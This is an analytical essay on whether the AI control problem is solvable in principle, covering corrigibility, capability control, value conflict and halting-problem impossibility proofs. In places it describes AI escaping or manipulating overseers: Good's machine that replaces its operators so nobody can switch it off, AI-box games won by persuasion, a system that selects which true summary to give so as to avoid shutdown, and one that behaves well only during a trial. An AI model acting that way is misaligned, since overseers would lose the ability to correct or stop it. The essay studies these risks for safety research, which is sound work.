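# Whether the AI control problem is solvable in principle

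## What is the AI control problem, and what would count as solving it?

The AI control problem is the question of how people can keep reliable control of AI systems that are at least as capable as they are. It belongs to AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm, and it draws on computer science, control engineering, economics and philosophy. Mathematicians were already writing about it in the 1950s. Some people who work on the problem think it has no solution. Others think a solution exists but nobody will find it soon enough, or that people can get by without a final one. Part of this disagreement is about machines, but much of it is about what "control", "solve" and "in principle" mean. Each term has several meanings, and an argument that works for one meaning can fail for another.

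### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre objects that "human-level" doesn't specify which humans or which abilities. He prefers to define AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy probably matters most for control, since a system that acts only when asked is easier to manage than one that carries out long plans by itself.

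Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly all intellectual tasks. This definition sets a minimum level of ability but no maximum. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls a system that only just reaches that minimum a "minimal superintelligence". A method that controls such a system might well fail on a much stronger one.

Control is the lasting ability of people to direct, limit, correct and stop an AI system. Most writers mean roughly this, but Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even long discussions of losing control seldom define it. They define control, without reference to AI, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It comes in degrees and always belongs to somebody, so one group can be in control of a situation in which another has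 lost it. They also give the example of a farmer who brings in a great harvest but goes hungry because he cannot cook. People who could stop every AI system at will might likewise fail to get what they need. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish oversight from control and warn that rules requiring "human oversight" may write vague ideas of both into law.

An AI system is aligned if it has the aims its makers or users intend. Alignment is one possible route to control, but a system can be aligned without being under control, and vice versa. A system that shares its owner's aims but ignores every order, because it knows better how to achieve them, is aligned but out of control. Hostile aims don't rule out control either, since a system that has them could be kept in a sealed room with a working off switch, which would keep it under control at least for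 now.

Corrigibility is an agent's readiness to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating its overseers. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) describe it as following a human overseer's instructions "without inappropriately influencing them". The condition about influence is needed because a system could obey every order and still get its own way by influencing which orders it receives.

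### Origins

Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) traces the worry about losing control of machines back to Samuel Butler, who in 1863 wanted people to destroy all machines before the machines became their masters. By 1951 Alan Turing expected that machines, once they could think, would at some stage "take control".

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), compared the intelligent machine to a slave. The owner wants the slave to be both intelligent and subservient, and Wiener thought that nobody could have both in full. For example, a clever Greek slave with a duller Roman master must often have ended up controlling him. The analogy is weak in one respect, because the Greek had his own aims before anyone bought him, whereas a machine's designers choose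 its aims, or try to. The AI researchers Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter have called this the "one key advantage" that humans hold.

Wiener's other argument is about speed and does not depend on the slave analogy. He granted that people may be unable to build a machine whose behaviour they could never understand. But they might understand it only years or generations after the machine has finished its work, when criticism is useless, just as a driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall before braking. His evidence was modest. Checkers programs that learned from experience could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He concluded that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt should be sure of the purpose they have put into it.

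In 1965 the British mathematician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. He had argued since 1959 that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, which would set off an "explosion" of improvement. Good famously called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided, as Gizmodo quotes him, that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Most quotations omit that condition. So Good saw the control problem and expected the machine to help solve it.

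He also considered the obvious remedy of switching off the power. In a 1970 paper, which Muehlhauser reproduces in part, Good imagined a machine that recommends its own operators, has them well paid, and later replaces them with robots so that nobody is left to turn it off. He advised people to watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians.

### Two families of method

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the problem its best-known modern form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He treated it as a principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting an agent to serve your interests when it has other interests or more knowledge. Economists know the version in which a sponsor hires people to build something, and Bostrom added one in which the developer is the principal and the AI system is the agent. Observing the agent during a trial period, the usual remedy with employees,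 is unreliable here because a capable system could behave well during the trial and then stop.

Bostrom sorted the remaining remedies into two families. Capability control limits what a system can do. The reading guide *Superintelligence 13* lists his main examples:

- Boxing cuts the system's contact with the outside world to a minimum.
- Incentive methods arrange the surroundings so that cooperation pays.
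- Stunting holds back the system's abilities or its information.
- Tripwires are secret tests that trigger a shutdown when the system oversteps a set limit.

Motivation selection shapes what a system wants. Developers might write aims or rules directly into it, or give it aims so narrow that it has no reason to interfere with the wider world. They might specify a procedure for working out what people value and have the system carry it out. Or they might start from a mind that already has decent motives, such as a copy of a human brain, and make it smarter.

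Capability control is often considered a poor permanent answer because a boxed system does little useful work and somebody less careful can build an unboxed one. *Superintelligence 13* also presents an opposing argument that deserves more attention, which is that a constrained system might do enough good work to bring people to a safer position, even if the constraints would not hold forever. In practice the families depend on each other. An off switch limits capability, but it works only while the system lets people reach it, which depends on the system's motives. Corrigibility is the attempt to give the system a motive that keeps the switch usable.

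### What being in control looks like

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is the most persistent defender of the view that the problem has no solution. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, gathers several dozen earlier definitions and condenses them into one question: how people can stay "safely in control" while they enjoy the benefits of an intelligence superior to their own. He then asks what control would look like, with the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. The car might respond in four ways:

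- Under *explicit control* it stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under *implicit control* it stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder of the road.
- Under *aligned control* it works out that the passenger is probably looking for a restroom, and pulls in at the next rest stop.
- Under *delegated control* it does not wait for an order. It drives to the gym, because it calculates that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

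With each step down the list, the car's judgement replaces more of the passenger's. Yampolskiy says that under delegated control the AI is in charge. If control is an ability that people have, delegated control isn't control, even if it makes the passenger healthier. He also argues that no point on the scale offers both control and safety.

*Control Inversion* (Aguirre, 2025) lists five requirements for people to keep "meaningful human control": comprehensibility, goal modification, behavioural boundaries, decision override and emergency shutdown. In the car example, this might mean that the passenger can find out why the car is heading where it is, and can change its goal for this and later trips. The car would never do certain things, such as driving on the pavement, whatever the destination. The passenger could also override a single turn and, if all else fails, cut the power.

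These powers are independent of Yampolskiy's types, which describe how the car interprets an order. A car that guesses its passenger wants a restroom may still have an emergency switch, which the passenger can use if she only wanted some air. A car that obeys every command literally could still be impossible to understand or reprogram. Control in this sense also differs from trust. A patient under anaesthetic has almost none of these powers over her surgeon but may be right to trust him. Aguirre argues that people could not in practice hold all five powers over a superintelligence, whatever its aims.

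### Universal claims and existence claims

Many arguments about control depend on the difference between a claim about all possible systems (a universal claim) and a claim that at least one system with some property exists (an existence claim).

Suppose someone claims that a rule of thumb sorts every mushroom correctly into edible and poisonous. This is a universal claim, so a single deadly species that the rule classes as edible refutes it. "Some mushroom is safe to eat" is an existence claim, so one harmless species proves it. Even if the rule fails, a cook can serve mushrooms safely if she can confidently identify one edible kind and leaves the doubtful ones unpicked. However, her knowledge does not protect people whose cook picks whatever he finds.

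"Some procedure can judge every program safe or unsafe" is a universal claim about programs, and refuting it does not refute the existence claim that some capable design is controllable. Refuting the existence claim would require showing that every capable design fails, including designs that nobody has thought of yet. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the problem, made this point in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes. He wrote that calling friendly AI impossible is a statement about every possible mind design, and that one counterexample would falsify it.

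Yampolskiy agrees that people can completely verify and control some simple AI, such as a program that plays tic-tac-toe. His argument concerns the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps rewriting and improving itself. If people can control that, he reasons, they can control the easier cases too. That seems right, but a proof that nobody can control a self-rewriting superintelligence would not show that nobody can control an AGI whose makers prevent it from rewriting itself. To close this gap, Yampolskiy adds that advancing technology will eventually force people to face the hardest case, but that is a forecast, which mathematics cannot prove.

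### "Impossible" and "in principle"

Yudkowsky observed that people use "impossible" to mean either that someone has a mathematical proof of impossibility from specified axioms, or simply "I can't see any way to do that". He admitted that he had only ever used it in the second sense. A proof settles the matter only as far as its axioms fit the world, but failing to see a way is much weaker evidence. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, has argued that cleanly stated algorithmic problems usually either get solved within about ten years or turn out to be provably impossible, and that early failures are little evidence of which it will be.

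"Solvable in principle" is slippery too, and can mean at least four things:

- *Logically possible*: the idea of a controllable superintelligence contains no contradiction.
- *Physically possible*: the laws of nature and a finite supply of time, energy and matter allow one. A safety check that would take longer than the age of the universe passes the logical test and fails this one.
- *Reachable from where we are*: some path leads to such a system from present knowledge, present institutions and the kinds of machine that people already build.
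- *Reachable in time*: people can get to the end of that path before someone builds a superintelligence that nobody controls.

Each meaning requires more than the one above it, and people who seem to contradict each other are often using different ones. Yudkowsky believed that the problem was solvable "in principle and in difficult practice". He said he would feel relaxed about humanity's chances given 200 years and no penalty for failure. He also suspected that nobody would get around to solving it in time, which is consistent with believing it solvable.

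The distinction also resolves an apparent contradiction in Aguirre, who describes the coming systems as "fundamentally uncontrollable" yet grants that a route to controlled superintelligence "might theoretically exist". That route would require formal verification (machine-checked mathematical proof that a system meets its specification), great care, slow growth in capability, and a near-complete reversal of current practice. Aguirre concedes that a controllable design may be logically possible, perhaps physically possible, but denies that the present course leads to it. Wiener's point about speed is similar, since he holds that people can understand the machine in principle but will do so too late.

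Yampolskiy's best-known complaint concerns the weakest of these meanings. He says researchers put great effort into controlling advanced AI on the assumption that the problem is solvable, but nobody has published a proof or even a rigorous argument that it is, "even in principle". Computer scientists normally check first that a problem isn't in a class of unsolvable ones. His description of the literature seems fair up to 2022, and he reports that the pessimists he surveyed had no proofs either.

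The complaint that nobody has proved the control problem solvable is less convincing as a demand for such a proof. The usual way to prove that something can exist is to produce it, so a proof of solvability would often be most of a solution. The Wright brothers built an aeroplane without first proving that one was possible. The complaint does show that optimists cannot take solvability for granted, and an answer would be useful either way. Christiano thinks that a demonstration of impossibility would make it easier for everyone to agree not to build dangerous systems, since nobody wants an unaligned one.

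### How much success is enough

The strictest standard is a guarantee for every possible system, meaning assurance that a failure cannot happen, given stated assumptions. One author whom Yampolskiy quotes calls this the "global" control problem, in which no advanced AI anywhere may escape human control, and offers a short proof that it has no solution. The argument is that even if someone proves an advanced AI program safe, someone else can copy it, remove the safety properties and spread the altered version so widely that nobody can recall it, which leaves an unsafe AI outside human control.

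The argument is sound within its limits, but it grants the existence claim by assuming that a provably safe advanced AI exists. It also assumes that no law, guard or lock stops the person with the altered copy. Its main lesson is that one safe design would not make the world safe.

A more modest standard asks for a guarantee covering one known design. People must be able to recognise the design as safe, because otherwise it is of little use to anyone choosing what to build. Carlsmith's standard is close to this one, though he doesn't ask for a guarantee. He says people have solved the problem if they have built superintelligent agents, can safely draw on those agents' main abilities, have access to the main benefits, and have not lost control along the way. If they built such agents and avoided disaster, but could not safely use the agents' main abilities, they would have "handled" the problem.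 If they never built them, they would have "avoided" it. He counts avoidance as a real option, even if it means giving up some of the benefits.

Carlsmith deliberately leaves out several stricter demands. His solution need not work for the most powerful systems physically possible, keep pace with reckless competitors, or last for ever, or even for the next few decades. He acknowledges that one developer could solve the problem in his sense and everyone could lose control soon afterwards to a rival's system. He accepts this because the successful developer would by then have safe, superintelligent help with whatever came next, which is close to what Good hoped for in 1965.

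The least demanding of the main standards is a risk bound: assurance that the chance of failure over a stated period stays below a stated number. The period has to be part of the statement because small risks add up. Suppose an AI system rewrites itself *n* times, and each rewrite independently carries a probability *p* of destroying the property that kept it safe. The chance of at least one failure is then

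1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If each rewrite has a one in a thousand chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in a thousand rewrites is about 63%. Keeping that chance below 1% would require a risk of no more than about one in 100,000 per rewrite. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, and people might learn to make later rewrites safer, so the formula illustrates the problem but can't be used to predict the actual risk.

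Yudkowsky used this standard when he described what a proof of impossibility would have to establish. It would need to show either that an AI cannot keep its aims knowably stable through many rounds of self-modification with a "bounded low cumulative failure probability", or that nobody can tie those aims to what the programmers intended with a similarly low chance of failure. Proving that the risk can never be exactly zero would not be enough.

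Yampolskiy does not count a bound on risk as success. He thinks people can at best hope for safer AI that is never 100% safe, and that where extinction is at stake "there is no such thing as partial safety". Taken strictly, this standard would reject a system with a one-in-a-trillion chance of disaster as well as one that fails half the time. It would also reject most alternatives, since a world that gives up advanced AI still faces pandemics and nuclear war with no guarantee of safety. His stronger point is that people will not, and should not, tolerate from advanced AI the error rate they accept from one another. How low the risk must be depends partly on values, so a theorem about programs cannot settle it.

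## Is the problem well defined?

If the acceptable level of risk depends on values, it matters whether people's values are definite enough to build a machine around. Yampolskiy calls the control problem "ill-defined", and the definitions he collected bear him out. One asks only that AI systems "not do nasty things". Another asks for machines that carry out what humanity would wish if it knew more and thought faster. The most exact one he quotes is Worley's. Take a person or group *H*, an AI system *A* and a set of choices *X*, and write *U* for how highly each of them rates a choice. Then *A* is aligned with *H* over *X* if, for all *x* and *y* in *X*,

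*U<sub>H</sub>*(*x*) ≤ *U<sub>H</sub>*(*y*) implies *U<sub>A</sub>*(*x*) ≤ *U<sub>A</sub>*(*y*).

In words, *A* likes *y* at least as much as *x* whenever *H* does. Worley acknowledges that if *H* is humanity, the utility function *U<sub>H</sub>* may not exist, because humanity may not have consistent preferences.

### Values that conflict

In *Is AI Alignment Possible?*, the philosopher Vinding argues that the problem has no precise solution even in principle. He describes the usual project as mapping human preferences to a machine's goals, and complains that researchers study the mapping and the machine but hardly look at the preferences, which contradict each other. Some people, such as the philosopher David Benatar, think the ideal number of sentient beings in the future is zero, while many classical utilitarians, who want to maximize total happiness, think it should be enormous. Measuring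 these preferences better would not resolve the disagreement. Any single goal will therefore conflict badly with the values of many people.

Vinding calls this point trivial, and he is right about it. The harder question is whether a fair compromise could stand in for agreement. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, shows that compromise has problems of its own. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe own an AI system that manages a piece of land, and they rank its possible uses like this:

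| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Forest | Housing | Farmland |
| Ben | Housing | Farmland | Forest |
| Chloe | Farmland | Forest | Housing |

Ana and Chloe prefer forest to housing, Ana and Ben prefer housing to farmland, and Ben and Chloe prefer farmland to forest. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Whatever the system does with the land, two of the three owners would have preferred the same alternative.

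The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a limit on rules that turn every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. If such a rule follows unanimous preferences and ranks any two options only by how people rank those two, it makes one person a dictator whose preferences always win.

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, doubts that Arrow's theorem matters much for AI. It depends partly on treating different people's preferences as impossible to compare, and an AI system might be able to compare them. If Ana would be heartbroken to lose the forest and the others hardly mind, the tie is easy to break. Eckersley sees more serious trouble in population ethics, where similar circles can arise inside one person's head. One of his examples goes roughly as follows:

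1. Start with a population of equally and extremely happy people. Make them all slightly happier, and add a crowd of people whose lives are barely worth living. Nobody has lost anything, so the result is not worse.
2. Now level everyone out, at a point still very low but a little above where the crowd was. If the crowd is large enough, this more equal world is at least as good.
3. Make everyone in the levelled world slightly happier. That is plainly better.
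4. So a huge population of barely tolerable lives is better than the extremely happy one. But many people are also sure that some extremely happy population is at least as good as any number of barely tolerable lives.

Nobody can keep all four judgements and rank the outcomes consistently. Having a machine learn values from human feedback doesn't help, because people's answers will contain the same conflict. Eckersley prefers to give the machine an uncertain objective, such as a probability that one outcome is better than another. He proves that this uncertainty has a minimum. Any consistent ranking must violate at least one judgement in a circle of *n*, so the probabilities of violating each one add up to at least 1, and at least one judgement has a probability of 1/*n* or more of being violated. For the circle above, that is 25%. When the machine is too uncertain, it can ask a person. Eckersley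 also conjectures, without proof, that uncertain machines would be more tolerant of people who get in their way.

AI companies already settle such conflicts, mostly without announcing it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, human annotators compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from those comparisons to score answers, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that under idealised conditions the standard method ranks answers exactly as the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule, would. An answer's Borda score is its average share of the vote against the alternatives. Forest, housing and farmland each score one half, so the reward model would rate them equally.

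However, the rule is sensitive to near-copies. If someone adds a second housing plan that differs only in roof colour, and nobody cares about roofs, forest scores 5/9, each housing plan 1/2, and farmland 4/9, so forest wins because housing was listed twice. This problem arises in practice because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer.

It is less clear how common voting circles are. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Liu and colleagues that the probability of a circle approaches one as the pool of annotators grows. That cannot be true in general, because with three options and completely random rankings, the probability levels off at about 9% however many people vote. The result presumably requires very many possible answers.

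Conitzer and colleagues, as reported in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), reply that the task is to choose a principled way of combining people's preferences, not to find one true preference. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, considers a similar proposal to align AI with whatever principles a fair process produces, and objects that this only replaces the problem of finding the right values with the problem of defining a fair process. It does, but the new problem is one that is easier to settle. People who will never agree about taxes can often agree to hold an election, and parliaments have kept working since Arrow published his theorem. Vinding accepts that rough compromise rules are worth having, and thinks they are the most anyone can hope for.

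### Wants that nobody has yet

Vinding also objects that even a single person's preferences are incomplete. A brain contains far less information than a full description of the world, so nobody can have precise preferences about all of it. People's coarse preferences leave countless present dilemmas unresolved, and even more future ones. Guessing what someone would decide is unreliable because a little information can reverse a view. Vinding himself moved from classical utilitarianism to negative utilitarianism, which gives priority to reducing suffering, after meeting a few arguments he had not considered. Even a near-perfect scan of his brain beforehand would not have let a machine reliably predict the change.

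Some researchers hope to extrapolate a person's values by working out what she would want if she knew more and had thought longer. Vinding compares this to calling the evolution of our ancestors' DNA into ours a "DNA idealization", as if the human version had been hidden inside all along. He asks what our ancestors of ten million years ago wanted done about space colonisation, and how well anyone could predict from your brain today which dishes you will prefer in twenty years if the cooks use ingredients that nobody has invented yet.

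The point about information is too strong. A short rule can cover cases that nobody has listed. Someone who wants to win at chess, for example, has preferences about positions she has never seen. But the objection holds when a new situation doesn't fit the concepts people used to frame the rules.

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer tries to illustrate what it would be like to have options that humans cannot conceive of. Nobody can give an example of one, so he imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans. He assumes that the humans obey and asks what the ants could sensibly have told them to do.

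In the first of his seven stories, people build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. They know nothing about disease, because ants have no such concept, and are not much troubled when an epidemic empties the colonies. In the second, people have more freedom and get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they farm anteaters to have more to kill. In the next three, people learn about the fungus that is killing the ants, but their instructions limit them to familiar tasks, to giving the ants information, or to actions that an ant could recognise, and many colonies die each time. In the sixth, laboratories devoted to defending the ants cover Mars, but the ants must stay on Earth because the Ant Hill is sacred. In the last, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has decided, after some controversy, that ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light.

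Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has a meaning, since ants who could understand space travel would no longer be ants. He suggests that aligning such an intelligence may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that doing it really well would require solving every problem in philosophy. He doesn't call it hopeless, because computer scientists often find good-enough solutions to problems they cannot solve exactly, and many researchers may have in mind an AI much closer to people than people are to ants.

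The stories are also less gloomy about control than they first appear. In four of the seven, the ants die of a disease the humans did not cause. They miss a benefit that better instructions would have brought them. Conitzer describes only the anteater farms as worse for the ants than having no humans at all.

### Control against safety

Yampolskiy raises a different objection, which would apply even if everyone's values were clear. People sometimes give foolish or malicious orders. If an AI system obeys those orders, people are in control but not safe. If it overrules people for their own good, they may be safe, but the system is in control. Since Yampolskiy wants people to be "safely in control", he concludes that the problem has no satisfactory solution.

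Both dangers are real, but the dilemma omits the options between them. A pharmacist can refuse to fill a lethal prescription without running the patient's life. An AI system could likewise decline certain orders and otherwise wait for instructions, as long as it may never decline an order to stop. Somebody has to list the orders it may decline, and any list will fail in some cases, so people can't have total control and perfect safety at once. The same is true of cars and guns, and it doesn't rule out having a good deal of both control and safety.

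Yampolskiy also describes a paradox for systems that obey every explicit order. If such a system is told "Disobey!", it has to disobey to follow the order, and ignoring the order is also disobedience, so there is at least one order it cannot follow. The reasoning is sound, but it refutes only the claim that a system could obey every order anyone might give. A sergeant could not test whether he commands his troops by ordering them to disobey. A well-behaved system would point out that the order makes no sense and wait for another. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to achieve plausibly attainable goals, which already excludes this case.

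Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, goes further and claims that there is no possible world in which people control a superintelligence. Shortened, his argument runs:

1. A superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than every human.
2. Anyone who solves the control problem can limit what a superintelligence does.
3. Anyone who can limit a superintelligence is at least as intelligent as it is.
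4. So if people solved the control problem, some human would be at least as intelligent as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. Rudnick knows that this step fails for other minds. For example, a fungus called *Ophiocordyceps* can make an infected ant climb and bite down on a leaf, where the fungus grows out of the ant's body. He thinks superintelligence is different, partly because nobody can beat the program AlphaZero in a fair game of chess, and he sees controlling a superintelligence as a similar game played across the whole world. He also cites two games in which Yudkowsky, playing a boxed AI over a text link, persuaded his human gatekeeper to let him out. These examples are evidence about what would probably happen. To show that control fails in every possible world, Rudnick would have to find a contradiction in the idea of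 a controlled superintelligence. There is no contradiction in being both brilliant and locked up, since many clever people have been imprisoned.

Rudnick raises a better objection to his own argument. People might give a system a goal while it is still weak, and the system might keep that goal as it becomes more powerful. He replies that this would not be "significant" control, which has to last as long as the system does. Goals can drift, and a cosmic ray might flip a bit in the machine's memory, so nobody can know that the goal will last. But not knowing whether the goal will last doesn't make lasting control impossible. The goal does last in some possible world, which is enough to refute him. His argument does give reason to doubt that control can be guaranteed, but most engineers would already accept that.

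### Solving or maintaining

The Effective Altruism Forum post *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* objects to the word "solve". It likens relations between people and AI to marriages, alliances and economies, which need continual attention because everyone involved keeps changing. Großmann likewise concludes that AI safety is a continuing challenge that nobody can settle once and for all by verifying some property of a model.

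This is a good objection to anyone who expects a single technical result to settle the matter. It is a weaker objection to the control problem itself, since control as a lasting ability always had to be maintained. One commenter on the post replied that a system generally competent at managing and negotiating such things would itself be a solution. Maintenance can also have an exact standard, such as a risk bound. The comparison with marriage is less reassuring than it sounds, because the post puts the divorce rate at about 40%, and divorced people can marry again. If a failure of control could be final, people would need to maintain control much more reliably than they maintain marriages.

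### A narrower target

Many alignment researchers have a narrower aim than giving a machine humanity's values. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) calls an AI system aligned with its operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". A system that buys apples because it believes H likes them, when she prefers oranges, has made a mistake but is still aligned, because it was trying to do what she wanted. Christiano called this property intent alignment on the podcast AXRP (2021). It requires no agreement among eight billion people, and a system that is unsure what its operator wants can ask her.

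Christiano admits that the definition is "extremely imprecise". It is unclear what "trying" means for a machine. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but people do not generally try to have as many as possible, so a system need not be trying to achieve what training selected it for. He thinks "what H wants" is even more problematic.

Carlsmith uses a different standard, safe access to the main benefits, which does not require "complete alignment", meaning AI that fully shares the values people would hold after ideal reflection. He expects most of the behaviour worth preventing to be clear-cut. For example, if a system's written rules, read literally, implied that it should kill everyone in some situation its designers had never considered, it would be safe to say that they did not intend that. A reader of Carlsmith's earlier notes objected that people get by in everyday life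 without a theory of one another's deeper values only because they seldom push each other into radically new circumstances, whereas superintelligence might do so constantly.

Much of the vagueness in "realise human values" does not carry over to "stay correctable and avoid catastrophe". Benatar and a classical utilitarian could both want a working off switch, since neither would want a machine to settle their disagreement by accident. A majority vote between "stop" and "continue" also cannot produce a cycle, because cycles need at least three options, as does Arrow's theorem. Ana, Ben and Chloe can therefore have an exact rule for shutting their system down even though they have no consistent view of what it should do with the land. They might agree that any one of them can stop it and that all three must consent before it restarts.

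Vinding's point about unknown future wants actually supports making AI correctable. If people can still correct an AI later, nobody has to predict now what they will want in twenty years.

Extinction is clearly a catastrophe, but other cases are less clear. If people freely handed most of their power to AI systems, Carlsmith would not count that as a loss of control. But if control is defined as a lasting ability that people have, they would lose it if they could not take the power back. Specifying "avoid catastrophe" exactly enough for a proof is even harder than deciding which cases count.

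The problem also leaves undefined who gives the orders. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, objects that the usual description of alignment does not specify whose values count. The candidates include users, shareholders, developers and voters, and a system that takes correction from one of these groups may have to resist it from another. A rule for shutdown works only after someone has decided who has the authority to order it and who may replace them. That is a political decision, and people make such decisions about armies and central banks, though not always well. It has to come first because, as Großmann points out, if nobody fixes the relevant intention in advance, people can call almost any harm "unintended" afterwards.

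Manipulation is probably the more difficult gap. Carey and Everitt's description of corrigibility depends mostly on what "inappropriately" means. An overseer might ask a system whether she should shut it down. If the system can give her either of two true summaries of the facts, and can predict that she will shut it down after reading one but not the other, then by choosing the summary it in effect makes the decision. Human advisers have some of this power too, but they can't predict their clients nearly so well.

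Carlsmith thinks that preventing flagrant manipulation would help a great deal, and that borderline cases usually matter less because they are less obviously bad. He grants that some might matter enormously. One could be what Großmann calls "performative target shift", in which AI systems slowly change the values by which people later judge them. If years of daily contact made people happy to let AI systems decide more, the overseers might approve of everything and still have lost something they once wanted to keep. Teachers and friends also change people's values, and this is not usually called manipulation. Any formal model of corrigibility has to define "inappropriately" exactly.

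## Does the halting problem show that a superintelligence cannot be controlled?

Even with an exact definition of harm, people would still have to find out whether a particular AI system will cause any. An AI system runs as a computer program, and mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no general method can answer some questions about programs. Several papers argue from this that nobody can fully control a superintelligence. The theorems are beyond dispute, but they are not enough to establish the papers' conclusions about control.

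### Programs that may never stop

A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine carries out step by step on some input. In 1936 Alan Turing described an idealised computer, the Turing machine, which has a fixed program and an unlimited tape for reading and writing symbols. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can run any program when given its code as input. Ordinary computers would be universal too if their memory were unlimited.

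Some programs finish and others run for ever. The halting problem asks for a procedure that takes any program and any input and works out, in finite time, whether the program will ever stop on that input. Turing proved that there is no such procedure. The argument is short:

1. Suppose there is one, and call it *D*.
2. Write a program *G* that takes the code of any program and uses *D* to find out whether that program stops when it receives its own code as input. If *D* answers yes, *G* goes into an endless loop. If *D* answers no, *G* stops.
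3. Run *G* on its own code. If *D* answers that *G* will stop, *G* loops for ever. If *D* answers that *G* will loop for ever, *G* stops.
4. Either way *D* is wrong about *G*, so no procedure is right about every program.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares *D* to a library catalogue that records whether each book will ever have a sequel. The catalogue fails when an author looks up the entry for his own book and then does the opposite of what it predicts.

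No single method can tell whether every program stops, but people can tell for many particular programs. For example, a program that only prints "hello" will stop, and one that only counts upwards will not.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost every question about what programs do. If some programs have a property of behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it has that property. Suppose someone could test whether any given program doubles whatever number it receives. To find out whether a program *M* ever stops, she could write a new program that first runs *M* and then doubles its own input. The new program doubles its input if *M* stops and never gives an answer if it doesn't. Her test would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

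Rice's theorem covers only a program's behaviour. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that a question about a program's description, such as whether it has at most 100 states, is easy to settle by counting. This exception is very useful in practice because some forms of code guarantee good behaviour, and a checker can look for those forms.

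### The containment proof

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) give the best-known application of these ideas to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They start from assumptions that strongly favor control, including that harm can be defined exactly in a programming language. They describe a superintelligent machine as a program *R* that takes the state of the world, *D*, as input and acts on the world according to its output. Controlling it then requires two procedures. *Harm*(*R*, *D*) determines whether running *R* on *D* will harm humans. *Control*(*R*, *D*) blocks the run if *Harm* returns yes and allows it if *Harm* returns no.

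The proof that *Harm* cannot exist goes like this:

1. Write a program called *HaltHarm*. It takes any program *T* and any input *I*, runs *T* on *I*, and then, if that run ever finishes, carries out a routine that harms humans.
2. Running *T* hurts nobody, because *T* is a pure computation with no connection to the outside world. So *HaltHarm* harms humans if *T* stops on *I*, and otherwise harms nobody.
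3. Suppose *Harm* gives the right answer for every program and every input. Then it gives the right answer for *HaltHarm* with any *T* and *I*.
4. That answer also reveals whether *T* stops on *I*. *Harm* would solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist.

This shows that nobody can sort all programs into harmful and harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues extend the result to superintelligence by assuming that the machine and the world are "arbitrarily complex". They infer that the machine must be able to run any program, that the world may present it with any input, and that the machine's language must include at least one operation that harms humans. They conclude that no algorithm solves the containment problem.

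The assumption moves the question from all possible machines to a single machine in all possible situations, which is closer to what the owner of a superintelligence would worry about. But it has little to do with intelligence. A laptop connected to a box of fireworks can also run any program, memory permitting, and has a harmful operation. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber, under strict discipline, is in effect a universal machine. By the same reasoning, such a man could not be contained either, yet prisons hold most of their inmates. A superintelligence might well be much harder to contain than a person, but that would be because of its intelligence, which the proof never uses.

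Being able to run any program does not make a machine dangerous either. Step 2 depends on this. *T* can be any program, and Alfonseca and colleagues still know that running it is harmless, because nothing connects it to the world. The formal model therefore contains at least one large class of safe programs, which anyone can recognise without predicting what they will compute. In real life it is less clear which operations can do harm, since a machine that only prints text may persuade someone to do something harmful. The halting problem has no bearing on that difficulty, which concerns people and the definition of harm.

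The paper also defines containment very strictly. A machine counts as containable only if some strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". A guard that stops every harmful run but also a few harmless ones does not meet this definition, though most people would be satisfied with such a guard.

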